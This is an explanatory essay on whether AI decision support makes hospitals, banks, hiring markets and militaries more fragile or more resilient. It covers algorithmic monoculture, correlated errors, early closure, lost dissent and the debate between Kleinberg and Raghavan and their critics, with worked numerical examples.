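# How AI decision support affects systemic risk: uniform judgement, early closure and lost dissent

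## What decision support is and how separate errors become one failure

Decision support is software that ranks, predicts or recommends while a person or an institution formally decides. Doctors, traders, lenders, officials and military staff increasingly use such advice, and much of it comes from few sources. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the EU body that monitors financial stability, note that thousands of companies use AI models from a very small number of providers. Researchers disagree about how this affects hospitals, credit markets or armed forces as whole systems. If many people receive the same advice, stop looking sooner and object less, a whole system may become more likely to fail at once. But software can also flag faint warnings that people overlook and help staff test a plan against more possibilities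 than they could work through by hand, which would make such failures rarer.

### Advice and automation

Decision support is older than current AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) includes both programs built from hand-written rules and those that use large language models. A tool may describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict what will happen next, or recommend an action, and some do all three. With decision support, a person has to accept the output and act on it, whereas a fully automated system puts its own output into effect. A wrong answer from a decision support tool therefore does no harm until someone relies on it.

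A hospital program that reads a patient's record and recommends an antibiotic is decision support, because the doctor still chooses which drug to prescribe. If the program sent the prescription to the pharmacy itself, it would be automation. US law makes a related distinction. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 statute exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the conditions, which include that the software must give its recommendation to a health professional and let that professional review the basis for it, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

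In a bank, a loan officer sees a credit score and decides whether to lend. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) describes 13 banks that discussed their systems with the central bank's supervisors. Ten used AI for credit scoring, generally to support a human decision, but they often automated decisions on small retail loans. At some banks the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked, so the phrase does not guarantee that a person decides whether to lend. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, warn against generalising from so small a sample.

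The EU's Court of Justice faced the same problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), it held that producing such a score already counts as an automated decision if the banks give it a determining role. The banks formally made the loan decisions, but Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

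In a military headquarters, staff may receive a ranked list of proposed targets, from which a commander chooses. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. Here too, a single piece of equipment can work either way. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target in manual mode, while the system engages it without an operator in "auto-fire" mode.

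So the formal definition leaves open how much the person really decides. One sign is the override, a human decision that differs from the system's recommendation. If overrides are very rare, the tool may in practice be automating the decision, or its advice may simply be good. The override rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

### What makes a risk systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that many parts of a system fail together and stop it from working. The concept comes from banking. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces it through several definitions. One of the most cited, by Kaufman and Scott, contrasts the breakdown of an entire system with breakdowns in its components. The legal scholar Schwarcz describes an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

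A system can fail through a chain, in which one institution's failure spreads to the next, or through common exposure, in which a single cause reaches every institution at the same time. Cecchetti and colleagues compare common exposure to a biological system that lacks diversity, which one change in climate can destroy. Decision support mainly affects common exposure, though a chain may follow. If many funds sell the same asset on the same advice, the falling price hurts funds that never received it.

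Monoculture is the usual term for many decision-makers relying on the same model, or on models that behave alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) distinguishes it from dependence on a shared technical component. CrowdStrike's security software was such a component, and a faulty update in July 2024 brought down millions of Windows machines. An outage like that is obvious, but a shared model can keep running normally while giving wrong answers, and institutions using it that compare their results will find that they match.

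Homogenisation and herding are related to monoculture but distinct from it. Homogenisation is the process by which decisions or judgements become more alike across people or institutions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Bommasani and colleagues with a measure of its effect on individuals, based on how far separate systems reject the same people. Herding means that people or institutions act alike because they follow one another or because they all respond to the same information or rule. It can happen without AI, and Cecchetti and colleagues point out that risk managers already learn the same theory from the same textbooks.

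### Average error and joint failure

Suppose 100 institutions each get 10% of their cases wrong, and all face the same case. On average, ten of them will get it wrong, whether they use 100 unrelated models or one shared model. An auditor who records each institution's error rate will find no difference between the two arrangements.

The number of errors varies much more around that average when the institutions share one model. With unrelated models, usually between about four and sixteen institutions err on a given case, and more than 30 err together in fewer than one case in a hundred million. With one shared model, all 100 institutions are right in nine cases out of ten and all 100 are wrong in the rest.

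Errors that occur together can do more harm than the same number spread over time, because many systems can absorb ten failures at once but not a hundred. A borrower wrongly refused by one bank can try another, and if a few funds misprice a bond, other funds can correct the price. Neither remedy works if the other banks or funds make the same mistake.

Institutions that share a model can still all fail at once when the model becomes more accurate. If the shared model errs on only 5% of cases, the average across 100 institutions falls to five errors per case, and every institution can truthfully report an improvement. But all 100 still fail together on one case in twenty, whereas 100 unrelated models would almost never all fail on the same case, even if each were less accurate. Testing models one at a time cannot reveal this risk, because it depends on whether they err on the same cases.

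### The arithmetic of correlated error

Most real systems lie between full independence and a single shared model. Error correlation, written r, measures where a system lies in that range. It is the degree to which two judges or models are wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. At r = 0, one judge's error doesn't help predict another's, while at r = 1 their errors rise and fall together.

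Let N judges each estimate some quantity, and let each have errors with variance s², a measure of how widely they scatter. Someone then averages the N estimates. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair of judges. There are N variances of size s², and N(N−1) ordered pairs whose covariance averages r·s². Dividing by N², because an average is a sum divided by N, gives

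variance of the average = [N·s² + N(N−1)·r·s²] / N² = (1−r)s²/N + r·s²

The part divided by N shrinks as more judges join, since their individual mistakes cancel. The r·s² part doesn't depend on N, so adding judges can't bring the total below it.

With N = 100 and s² = 1, the average of independent judges (r = 0) has variance 0.01. At r = 0.3 the variance is 0.007 + 0.3 = 0.307, about thirty times as large, and nearly all of it is the floor of 0.3. The average of these 100 correlated judges is only as reliable as the average of about 3.3 independent ones, and 3.3 is called the effective number of independent judgements. In general, this number is s² divided by the variance of the average, which equals N / (1 + (N−1)r) and can never exceed 1/r.

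| Average error correlation r | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be easy to miss in a small sample, makes 100 judges equivalent to about 17 independent ones. The same arithmetic applies to the 100 institutions above. The standard deviation of the number that err on a case is 3 at r = 0, about 17 at r = 0.3, and 30 when they all share one model.

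Clemen and Winkler (1985) already showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They called the upper limits on the precision of such a set "remarkably low". Ross, So and colleagues (2026) applied the variance formula to simulated markets of AI traders in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*.

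In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, using 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and roughly 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same error patterns. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas agreement among nine independent judges would justify near-certainty. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for labelling products in online shops, where 21 judge configurations with an average correlation of 0.36 supplied about 2.6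 effective votes. Errors were more closely correlated between configurations built on the same model family (0.53) than between those from different families (0.34).

The effective number is exact for the variance of an average but only a guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. It also depends on what counts as an error, so *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) says the target must be named explicitly. A panel can look varied while its average stays far from the spread of human answers. A bias that all judges share does not show up in the variance, and averaging does not reduce it.

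Agreement alone does not prove monoculture. Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them. Only agreement above this baseline is evidence of a common source. Hard cases can also raise agreement because they mislead everyone, and researchers dispute how to allow for them when measuring r.

### Suspected routes to failure, and suspected benefits

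Researchers suspect that decision support can lead to systemic failure by three routes. The most direct is uniform judgement, in which many decision-makers reach the same conclusion because they had the same advice, or advice from models with the same flaws. Speed makes this worse because anyone with a different view has less time to act on it. Cecchetti and colleagues cite flash crashes, sudden price collapses that fast automated trading has set off. They fear that AI could spread such fast reactions beyond high-frequency traders, although prices have so far recovered quickly and few institutions have suffered.

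Early closure happens within a single decision, when someone settles on an answer before examining the reasonable alternatives. Psychologists call this premature closure, and a confident recommendation at the start may encourage it. Automation bias also encourages it, because people tend to follow a machine's advice, or miss what it missed, despite contrary evidence. Under time pressure, people can easily skip the search for alternatives. American regulators recognise the danger. According to the National Law Review, the FDA considers how time-critical a decision is when it judges whether a clinician can really review the software's reasoning. Yet the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that, under its 2026 guidance, the agency will no longer enforce device requirements for software that offers a single clinically appropriate recommendation instead of a list.

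Dissent is a stated disagreement with a proposed decision, by a person or by a system assigned to object. People may dissent less when the proposal comes from a tool with a good record, since they must then dispute the tool's output as well as their boss's view. Blanchard and Bruun describe how a human can end up passively approving recommendations. Objections also take time to form, voice and answer, and if decisions are made fast enough, an objection arrives after the decision has taken effect. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists both over-reliance on such systems and a faster pace of war among its concerns in its *Frequently asked questions*.

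The variance formula shows how these routes reinforce one another. A reviewer who examines a case independently makes his or her own errors, which lowers r, but one who stops early or keeps a doubt private passes on the model's errors unchanged. If a hundred institutions each employ a reviewer of the second kind, they may have little more than one independent judgement among them.

Decision support may also have two benefits. It may catch weak signals, meaning early, faint or isolated evidence that something is going wrong, such as a pattern of card payments that no clerk would notice. It may help people test their assumptions by generating alternatives and running scenarios. Cecchetti and colleagues, despite their worries, accept that AI may help to identify and estimate rare extreme events. The ICRC accepts that well-designed decision support, properly used, may reduce harm to civilians.

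Opinion divides into three positions:

- Decision support makes systems more fragile, and Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved for a model of two competing employers that sharing a more accurate algorithm can lower the overall quality of their decisions even without any outside shock.
- Decision support can make systems more resilient through better detection and more consistent judgement, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, although they take the loss of independent information seriously.
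- The surrounding institution decides the outcome, a view that fits Burtch's interpretation of programming contests, where the choices people hand over to an AI assistant converge and the ones they keep for themselves stay varied.

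## The case that decision support makes systems more fragile

People who expect decision support to make systems more fragile often begin with an analogy to farming. If every field grows the same variety of wheat, one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Computer security researchers make the same point about networks in which every machine runs the same software. Citron and Pasquale, legal scholars quoted by Kleinberg and Raghavan, extend the comparison to lenders, whose converging methods of credit assessment "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

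The analogy with wheat can show that a danger is possible, but not how large it is. A loan officer can override a bad score, while wheat can't notice a disease and protect itself. The analogy also suggests that a shared algorithm improves decisions in most years, at the risk of a rare disaster. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem about two competing employers shows that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in ordinary times. "Unexpected shocks are therefore not needed to expose the risks of monoculture," they write.

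### Two firms and one ranking

In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. Each firm chooses to rank the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that a single vendor offers to both. The human evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either of them, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its ranking, and the second takes the highest candidate on its own ranking who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan judge the outcome by the total value of the two people hired.

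One model of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use is the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose there are three candidates. Ana would do excellent work, while Ben and Carl would add almost nothing, Ben slightly more than Carl. For a human evaluator, suppose each wrongly ordered pair divides a ranking's probability by three. The probabilities of the six possible rankings are then in the ratio 27:9:9:3:3:1, so the evaluator puts Ana first 69.2% of the time, second 23.1% and last 7.7%. For the algorithm, suppose each wrong pair divides the probability by 3.5. It then puts Ana first 73.1% of the time, second 20.9% and last 6.0%.

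These figures give each firm's chance of hiring Ana, averaged over who goes first:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 47.5% | 45.9% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 49.9% | 47.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 47.0% chance of hiring Ana, down from 47.5% when both used evaluators. In 1,000 rounds of hiring, neither firm hires Ana in about 60 rounds when both use the algorithm, compared with about 50 when both use evaluators.

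The two firms miss Ana only if both pass her over. When each firm uses its own evaluator, the firm that hires first passes her over 30.8% of the time, and the second firm does the same in 16.3% of those cases, so both miss her 5.0% of the time. When both firms use the algorithm, the first passes her over only 26.9% of the time. But the second firm then takes the next name on the same list, and in 22.2% of those cases it misses her too, so both miss her 6.0% of the time. The algorithm's ranking is more accurate, but the firms lose more from not having a second, independent evaluation than they gain from that accuracy.

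### The comparison with traffic

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every journey slower. Suppose 2,000 drivers travel from one town to another each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 50 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, and everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

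Now the council builds a very short link between the midpoints of the two routes, so that a driver can use both narrow roads and neither wide one. With all 2,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is still less than the 45 minutes a wide road takes. Every driver therefore uses both narrow roads, and the journey takes 80 minutes.

The algorithm is like the new link. Each firm is right to use it, given what the other firm does, but both end up worse off. Neither firm can fix this alone, because going back to its evaluator would cut its chance of hiring Ana from 47.0% to 45.9%. But while drivers are harmed by congestion, the firms are harmed by losing the independent second opinion that used to catch some of their mistakes.

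### When the theorem holds, and how much it matters

The theorem states that, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose although they would do better if both kept their evaluators. It rests on two conditions besides some technical ones:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is on average better than the second name on that list. A firm that hires second then gains from a fresh ranking.
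- The firm that hires second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate rival leaves better people behind.

The proof considers an algorithm that starts out exactly as accurate as an evaluator and gradually improves. At the start, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator, because of the first condition. If the algorithm were perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. Somewhere in between, the firm does equally well with either. At that point, whichever it chooses, it does worse than if both firms used evaluators, because of the second condition. Making the algorithm very slightly better makes the firm prefer the algorithm but leaves most of this loss in place.

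Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold with three candidates if the ranking errors follow a Gaussian or Laplacian distribution, two common bell-like distributions. But Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with 15 candidates and Laplacian errors where the conditions don't both hold, because the second firm did better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model, sharing a ranking doesn't make a firm worse off, so it should use the best one available.

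Sharing an algorithm also leaves the firms worse off only if its advantage over the evaluators is modest. In the example above, both firms adopt the algorithm and do worse as a result only if it ranks Ana first between about 71% and 75% of the time, compared with 69% for the evaluators. Below that range, one firm prefers to keep its evaluator, and above it, two firms sharing the algorithm do better than two firms with evaluators.

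The losses that Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) calculate are mostly small. In one example with two firms and three candidates, sharing an algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms choosing for themselves achieve at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, for any number of firms and sources of advice. Their proof requires that no hire has negative value and that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens if the sources are systematically biased, and disappears with enough bias. The 2021 model also allows hires who cost more than they produce, and in that case sharing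 can turn an overall gain into a loss.

The assumption that evaluators are independent is also open to doubt. Hedden and Raghavan point out that hiring managers share biases, such as favouring attractive candidates, so firms that replace their evaluators with a shared algorithm may lose less independence than the model implies. They add that a single algorithm could in principle combine many separate rankings.

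The theorem is also about the average quality of decisions, and doesn't prove that banks or hospitals will fail together. It matters for systemic risk because each firm may be acting sensibly when it joins a harmful monoculture, so competition won't necessarily correct it. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the harm can persist at a low level, with no disruption to draw attention to it. Their result is separate from the complaint that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere, because in their result the employers lose too.

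### The argument in finance

In finance, the main concern is that many institutions might move at once. Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, warned that broad adoption of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, could make financial firms more uniform and more interconnected. Gary Gensler, then a professor at MIT, later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's capital markets. Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, summarizes the five pathways to financial fragility that Gensler and Lily Bailey described.

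Two of these pathways, data and user interfaces, are directly relevant to advice. Firms tend to settle on the same few important datasets, and "models built on the same datasets are likely to generate highly correlated predictions". Firms could therefore buy and sell together even if different teams built their models. Standardised chatbots that give investment advice could cause the same herding among customers, perhaps across a whole class of assets. Gensler and Bailey also worried about model design, coordination between algorithms at different firms, and gaps in regulation, since lightly regulated start-ups may adopt deep learning sooner than banks.

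Much of this case is a forecast supported by precedents. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, the financial sector relied on three credit rating agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, to assess complex bundles of debt. This shows that an entire sector can depend on very few judges, but the agencies didn't use deep learning, so it doesn't show how often AI will cause the same problem.

The Bank of England paper *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* reports that deep learning models trained on the same data, with only subtle differences in settings such as the random number used to start training, made similar predictions but gave different explanations for them. A supervisor comparing such explanations from two banks could easily conclude that the banks had reached the same decision for independent reasons.

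As SEC chair, Gensler applied the argument to the large models on which other companies build their products. In *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law* (Gensler, 2024), he asked his audience to imagine 8,316 financial institutions relying on one such model or data source, a number he took from the film *Her*. He called network interconnectedness and monocultures "the classic problems that lead to systemic risk". According to VICE, he said regulators find the problem hard because most financial rules apply to individual banks, funds and brokers, while many of them use the same model.

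### Features of AI and sources of systemic risk

The most systematic version comes from Cecchetti and colleagues, writing for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board in December 2025. They begin with five sources of systemic risk that existed long before AI. Besides common exposure and interconnectedness, which lets losses spread in a chain, these are:

- Liquidity mismatch: banks owe money that depositors can demand at once but lend it out for years.
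- Lack of substitutability: a vital service has very few suppliers.
- Leverage: institutions invest borrowed money, which magnifies booms and busts.

They then take eleven existing features of AI and mark which of the five sources each could create or worsen. They link the difficulty of monitoring AI systems to all five sources and model uniformity to four. Nine of the features are linked to common exposure. The marks show whether the authors think a link exists, not how strong it is. They call their list of features speculative and incomplete.

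Cecchetti and colleagues argue that traditional stress tests could miss the danger from a flaw in a shared model or a corrupted update to its data, because these tests trace what banks owe one another, and two banks with no dealings may still use the same model. Discovering the flaw could also do damage if every user abruptly abandons positions that the model recommended. Some of the concentration among suppliers predates AI. They report that the four largest suppliers of financial risk management systems already have more than half the market.

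The committee has experimental evidence on trust. Klingbeil and colleagues found in 2024 that people who knew their advice came from an AI relied on it too much, following it even when it conflicted with the information in front of them and with their own interests. Other research the committee reviews found that people are wary of algorithms at first, trust them blindly once they rely on them, and, after seeing a mistake, abandon them faster than they would a human adviser. If bank staff behave the same way, too many would follow a shared model before its first public error, and they might all abandon it at once afterwards. This prediction is an inference from how individuals behave in experiments.

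The committee expects speed to make both problems worse, because fast reactions are harder to stop. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, derive a similar result mathematically. In their model, each investor decides whether to stay in a market or run from it. The market's resilience, θ, is the share of investors whose departure it can survive. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. A fraction μ of the investors are AI systems, which always get out when they try. Humans are slower and get out with probability p. A crisis then occurs whenever θ is below

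θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c is half of b and humans get out 80% of the time. With only human investors, θ* is 0.40. If half the investors are AI systems, it rises to 0.45. A market that could survive the loss of 42% of its investors would be safe in the first case but not in the second. Better information, by contrast, leaves θ* unchanged in the model but makes behaviour more extreme, so that either almost nobody runs or almost everybody does.

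The AI systems in this model trade without human approval, so the result applies to decision support only to the extent that people approve the AI's advice without delay. Simulations and past crashes are a better guide than this model to how real markets behave.

Finally, the committee is concerned that models learn from past data, in which extreme losses are rare. They may therefore underestimate such losses or fail to predict them. If every institution's model underestimates them in the same way, news that the risk is larger than estimated could start a run before any large loss has occurred.

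Cecchetti and colleagues attribute the risks to how companies and societies choose to use AI, and don't conclude that it must destabilise finance. In a policy note based on the report, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues judge that adjusting existing tools, such as rules on how much capital and cash banks must hold, is probably enough to keep the system resilient.

### How the routes compound

Uniform advice, early closure and lost dissent would be most dangerous if each made the next more likely, and Danielsson and Uthemann explain how that could happen. People first come to trust an AI system on simple, repetitive tasks. Managers then give it more important ones, until it reaches a job it can't do. Banks may promise to keep a person in charge of important decisions, but a competitor that removes the person can act faster. The economists call the result wrong-way risk, meaning that people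 rely on the system most when it is least reliable.

A long record of success does little to reveal the problem. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, puts the frequency of financial crises at one in 43 years. If the chance is the same every year, a new model has about a 79% chance of running for its first ten years without a crisis. Its users would then have a decade of good results but no evidence of how it performs in a crisis.

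When a model is usually right, checking its answers becomes harder to justify, because reviewers spend most of their time confirming correct ones. Suppose ten banks use the same model, and a serious error reaches all of them. At first, each bank has an independent reviewer with an 80% chance of catching the error, so the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. After years of good results, the reviewers look less carefully, and each has only a 10% chance of catching it. The chance that all ten miss it is then about 35%.

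Each bank has become only 4.5 times as likely to miss the error, but the chance that no bank catches it has risen by a factor of more than three million. The figures are invented and real reviewers are never fully independent, so the true change would be smaller, but its direction doesn't depend on the exact numbers. As long as reviewers work separately, even mediocre checking at many institutions protects the system well, and the system can lose that protection without any single institution becoming much worse.

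The same decline removes dissent. A reviewer who hasn't examined the case has no grounds to object, and one who has must argue against both the model and nine other banks that reached the same conclusion. If all ten sell the same asset, few buyers remain and the price falls further than the news justifies. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites as a precedent the "quant crisis" of August 2007, when funds running the same strategies sold at the same time. That episode shows that common strategies can cause a joint sell-off, but it isn't evidence that trust in AI advice had weakened anyone's checks.

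Supervisors are supposed to see risks that no single bank can, but Danielsson expects many of them to adopt the same few models as the banks because they can't afford to build their own. A supervisor's model would then miss the same danger that the banks' models miss. He also warns that when every institution reports the same assessment, people will take the agreement as evidence that the assessment is right.

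## The case that decision support makes systems more resilient

In the argument for fragility, disagreement is useful because a second person may catch what the first one missed, but people also disagree for reasons that help nobody. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes doctors who give identical patients different diagnoses, and officials who decide one way in the morning and another in the afternoon. The book defines noise as variability in judgements that should be identical. People who expect decision support to make systems more resilient start from the claim that software can remove a lot of this error, which organisations often don't know they have.

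### How much people disagree, and when it helps

Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters, the staff who price policies, to differ by about 10% when judging the same case. The underwriters differed by about 55%, according to Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. When an investment firm gave all its analysts the same accounts for one company, any two valuations differed by 44% on average, as Sibony recalls in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. Kahneman and Sibony call such a test a noise audit. It can be done without knowing the right answer, because it only compares the answers with one another.

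The total error in a set of judgements has two parts. Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter around that average. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

and noise costs as much accuracy as an equal amount of bias.

This formula scores judgements one at a time, but their combined effect on a system can be quite different. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies that should each cost $1,000. Its underwriters are right on average, but their quotes have a standard deviation of $200, so the mean squared error is 40,000. A program that always quotes $100 too little has a mean squared error of only 10,000, and most customers get a more accurate price from it. But the underwriters' errors largely cancel, leaving the insurer's total income typically off by about $2,000 out of $100,000, while the program's errors add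 up to a shortfall of $10,000. If every insurer buys the program, they all have that shortfall.

So variation protects a system when independent errors cancel in a total, or when one right judgement can make up for a wrong one, as when a second doctor catches a missed diagnosis. Often neither condition holds. A defendant who gets five years too many is not helped when another gets five too few. Even the insurer's errors stop cancelling if customers shop around for the lowest quote, because it then sells mostly underpriced policies. Where a single mistake is enough to cause the harm, adding independent judges makes harm more likely.

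Kahneman and Sibony don't want to remove all variation in judgement. Sibony stresses the word "unwanted" in their definition of noise, and Kahneman is happy for film reviewers to disagree, or for specialists on a team to judge different parts of a problem. They also doubt that people in organisations are as independent as they look. Sibony says that if the boss gives her inflation forecast first, everyone else's forecasts move towards it. An algorithm that replaces such a meeting may remove fewer independent judgements than there are people in the room.

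Algorithms remove noise, but Sibony accepts that they can also introduce a bias that all their users share. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, gives the example of a team at a shooting range whose shots land close together but away from the target. Anyone can predict where the next shot will land, so a shared bias is easier to correct than scatter, provided someone notices it.

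### The exclusion objection

Hedden and Raghavan examine the objections to monoculture one by one, mostly as they apply to hiring. The best-known comes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors. If every employer screens applicants with the same algorithm, a person it misjudges is rejected everywhere, while separate algorithms would give that person other chances. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this a systemic failure and compare how often it happens with how often it would happen if the decisions were independent. If three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, one applicant in eight is rejected everywhere, compared with one in two if the employers share an algorithm.

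Large employers do share screening tools. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), co-written by Creel, reports that more than 60% of companies on the Fortune 100 list of the largest American companies use the same résumé-screening service. One applicant accuses the software company Workday of blocking him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). The company faces a class-action hearing in March 2027 (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

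The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examined real results from pymetrics, whose models screen applicants for many companies. Applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere they apply below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The study also reanalysed an older experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large firms and found that the rate of rejection everywhere was very close to what independent decisions would produce, so the pattern seems peculiar to hiring by algorithm.

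Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job, however the firms rank them. A firm whose first choice has taken another job moves down its list, so the runner-up at one firm may well be hired by the next. Peng and Garg had already explained the mechanism in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023). With separate algorithms, each candidate has several chances of a high score, so firms with the same number of posts to fill must require a higher score than they would with a shared algorithm.

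Hedden and Raghavan give an example with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, with Firm 1 choosing first. Hedden and Raghavan assume that nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking of the candidates is equally likely.

With a shared algorithm there are six possible rankings. C goes without a job in the two that put C last, which is 2 of 6, or one third. With separate algorithms there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings, and C can miss out in two ways:

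- Firm 1 ranks A first (two rankings) and Firm 2 puts B above C (three rankings), which makes 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first (two rankings) and Firm 2 puts A above C (three rankings), which makes another 6.

The total is 12 of 36, again one third. This is more than the 4 pairs in which C comes last on both lists, because C can also miss out by coming second on both, if one firm ranks A first and the other ranks B first.

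Separate algorithms can also leave the same person without a job year after year. Suppose two firms each hire their top-ranked candidate. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, then B misses out. If both firms reverse their rankings the following year, B misses out again.

The equal odds depend on knowing nothing about the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm does that, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still can by accident. Hedden and Raghavan don't think any of these assumptions is obviously more realistic than the others.

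Hedden and Raghavan also disagree with Creel about what counts as exclusion. For her, an applicant whom no human considers has had no chance, whoever gets the job. They think being considered matters little if it doesn't lead to a job. Much of the evidence concerns the screening stage. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, simulated firms that each interview a quarter of applicants. If ten firms choose at random, about 6% of applicants get no interview (0.75¹⁰), compared with 75% if all ten use the same model and job description. But the simulation doesn't account for each applicant being able to take only one job, so it can't show how many would end up unemployed.

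Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge a weakness in the reply, which is that firms sharing a ranking may all pursue the same few people and leave posts empty. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) proved that if firms act strategically, the loss from acting separately disappears as the number of firms grows or as each firm hires fewer people. That guarantee does not extend to firms that simply follow the ranking.

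### Pooling many judgements in one system

Hedden and Raghavan concede more about information, accepting that several independent algorithms together provide more of it than one algorithm of the same quality. Peng and Garg proved, under certain assumptions, that as the number of firms with separate algorithms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches one. A candidate needs only one score above the bar, and the best candidates are the most likely to get one. The result fails if very large errors are common, because the highest scores then mostly reflect lucky errors and hiring becomes essentially random.

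The other concession is about learning, and Hedden and Raghavan consider it perhaps the most compelling objection. Suppose doctors choose between two drugs, and each prescribes the one with the better record so far. If the better drug happens to do badly early on, everyone who sees its record stops prescribing it, and no new results arrive to correct the record. If this happens 20% of the time, five groups of doctors with separate records would all abandon the better drug only about three times in 10,000. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in a model of this kind, separate records identify the better option more often than a shared one over a long enough period. The groups in their model start with the same few results, so they are less independent than the groups in this example.

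A shared system can avoid the trap if it experiments. Google and Netflix already include some results that they don't expect to be the best. A few people who don't follow the recommendations may also be enough, so even an override that turns out to be wrong can teach other users something.

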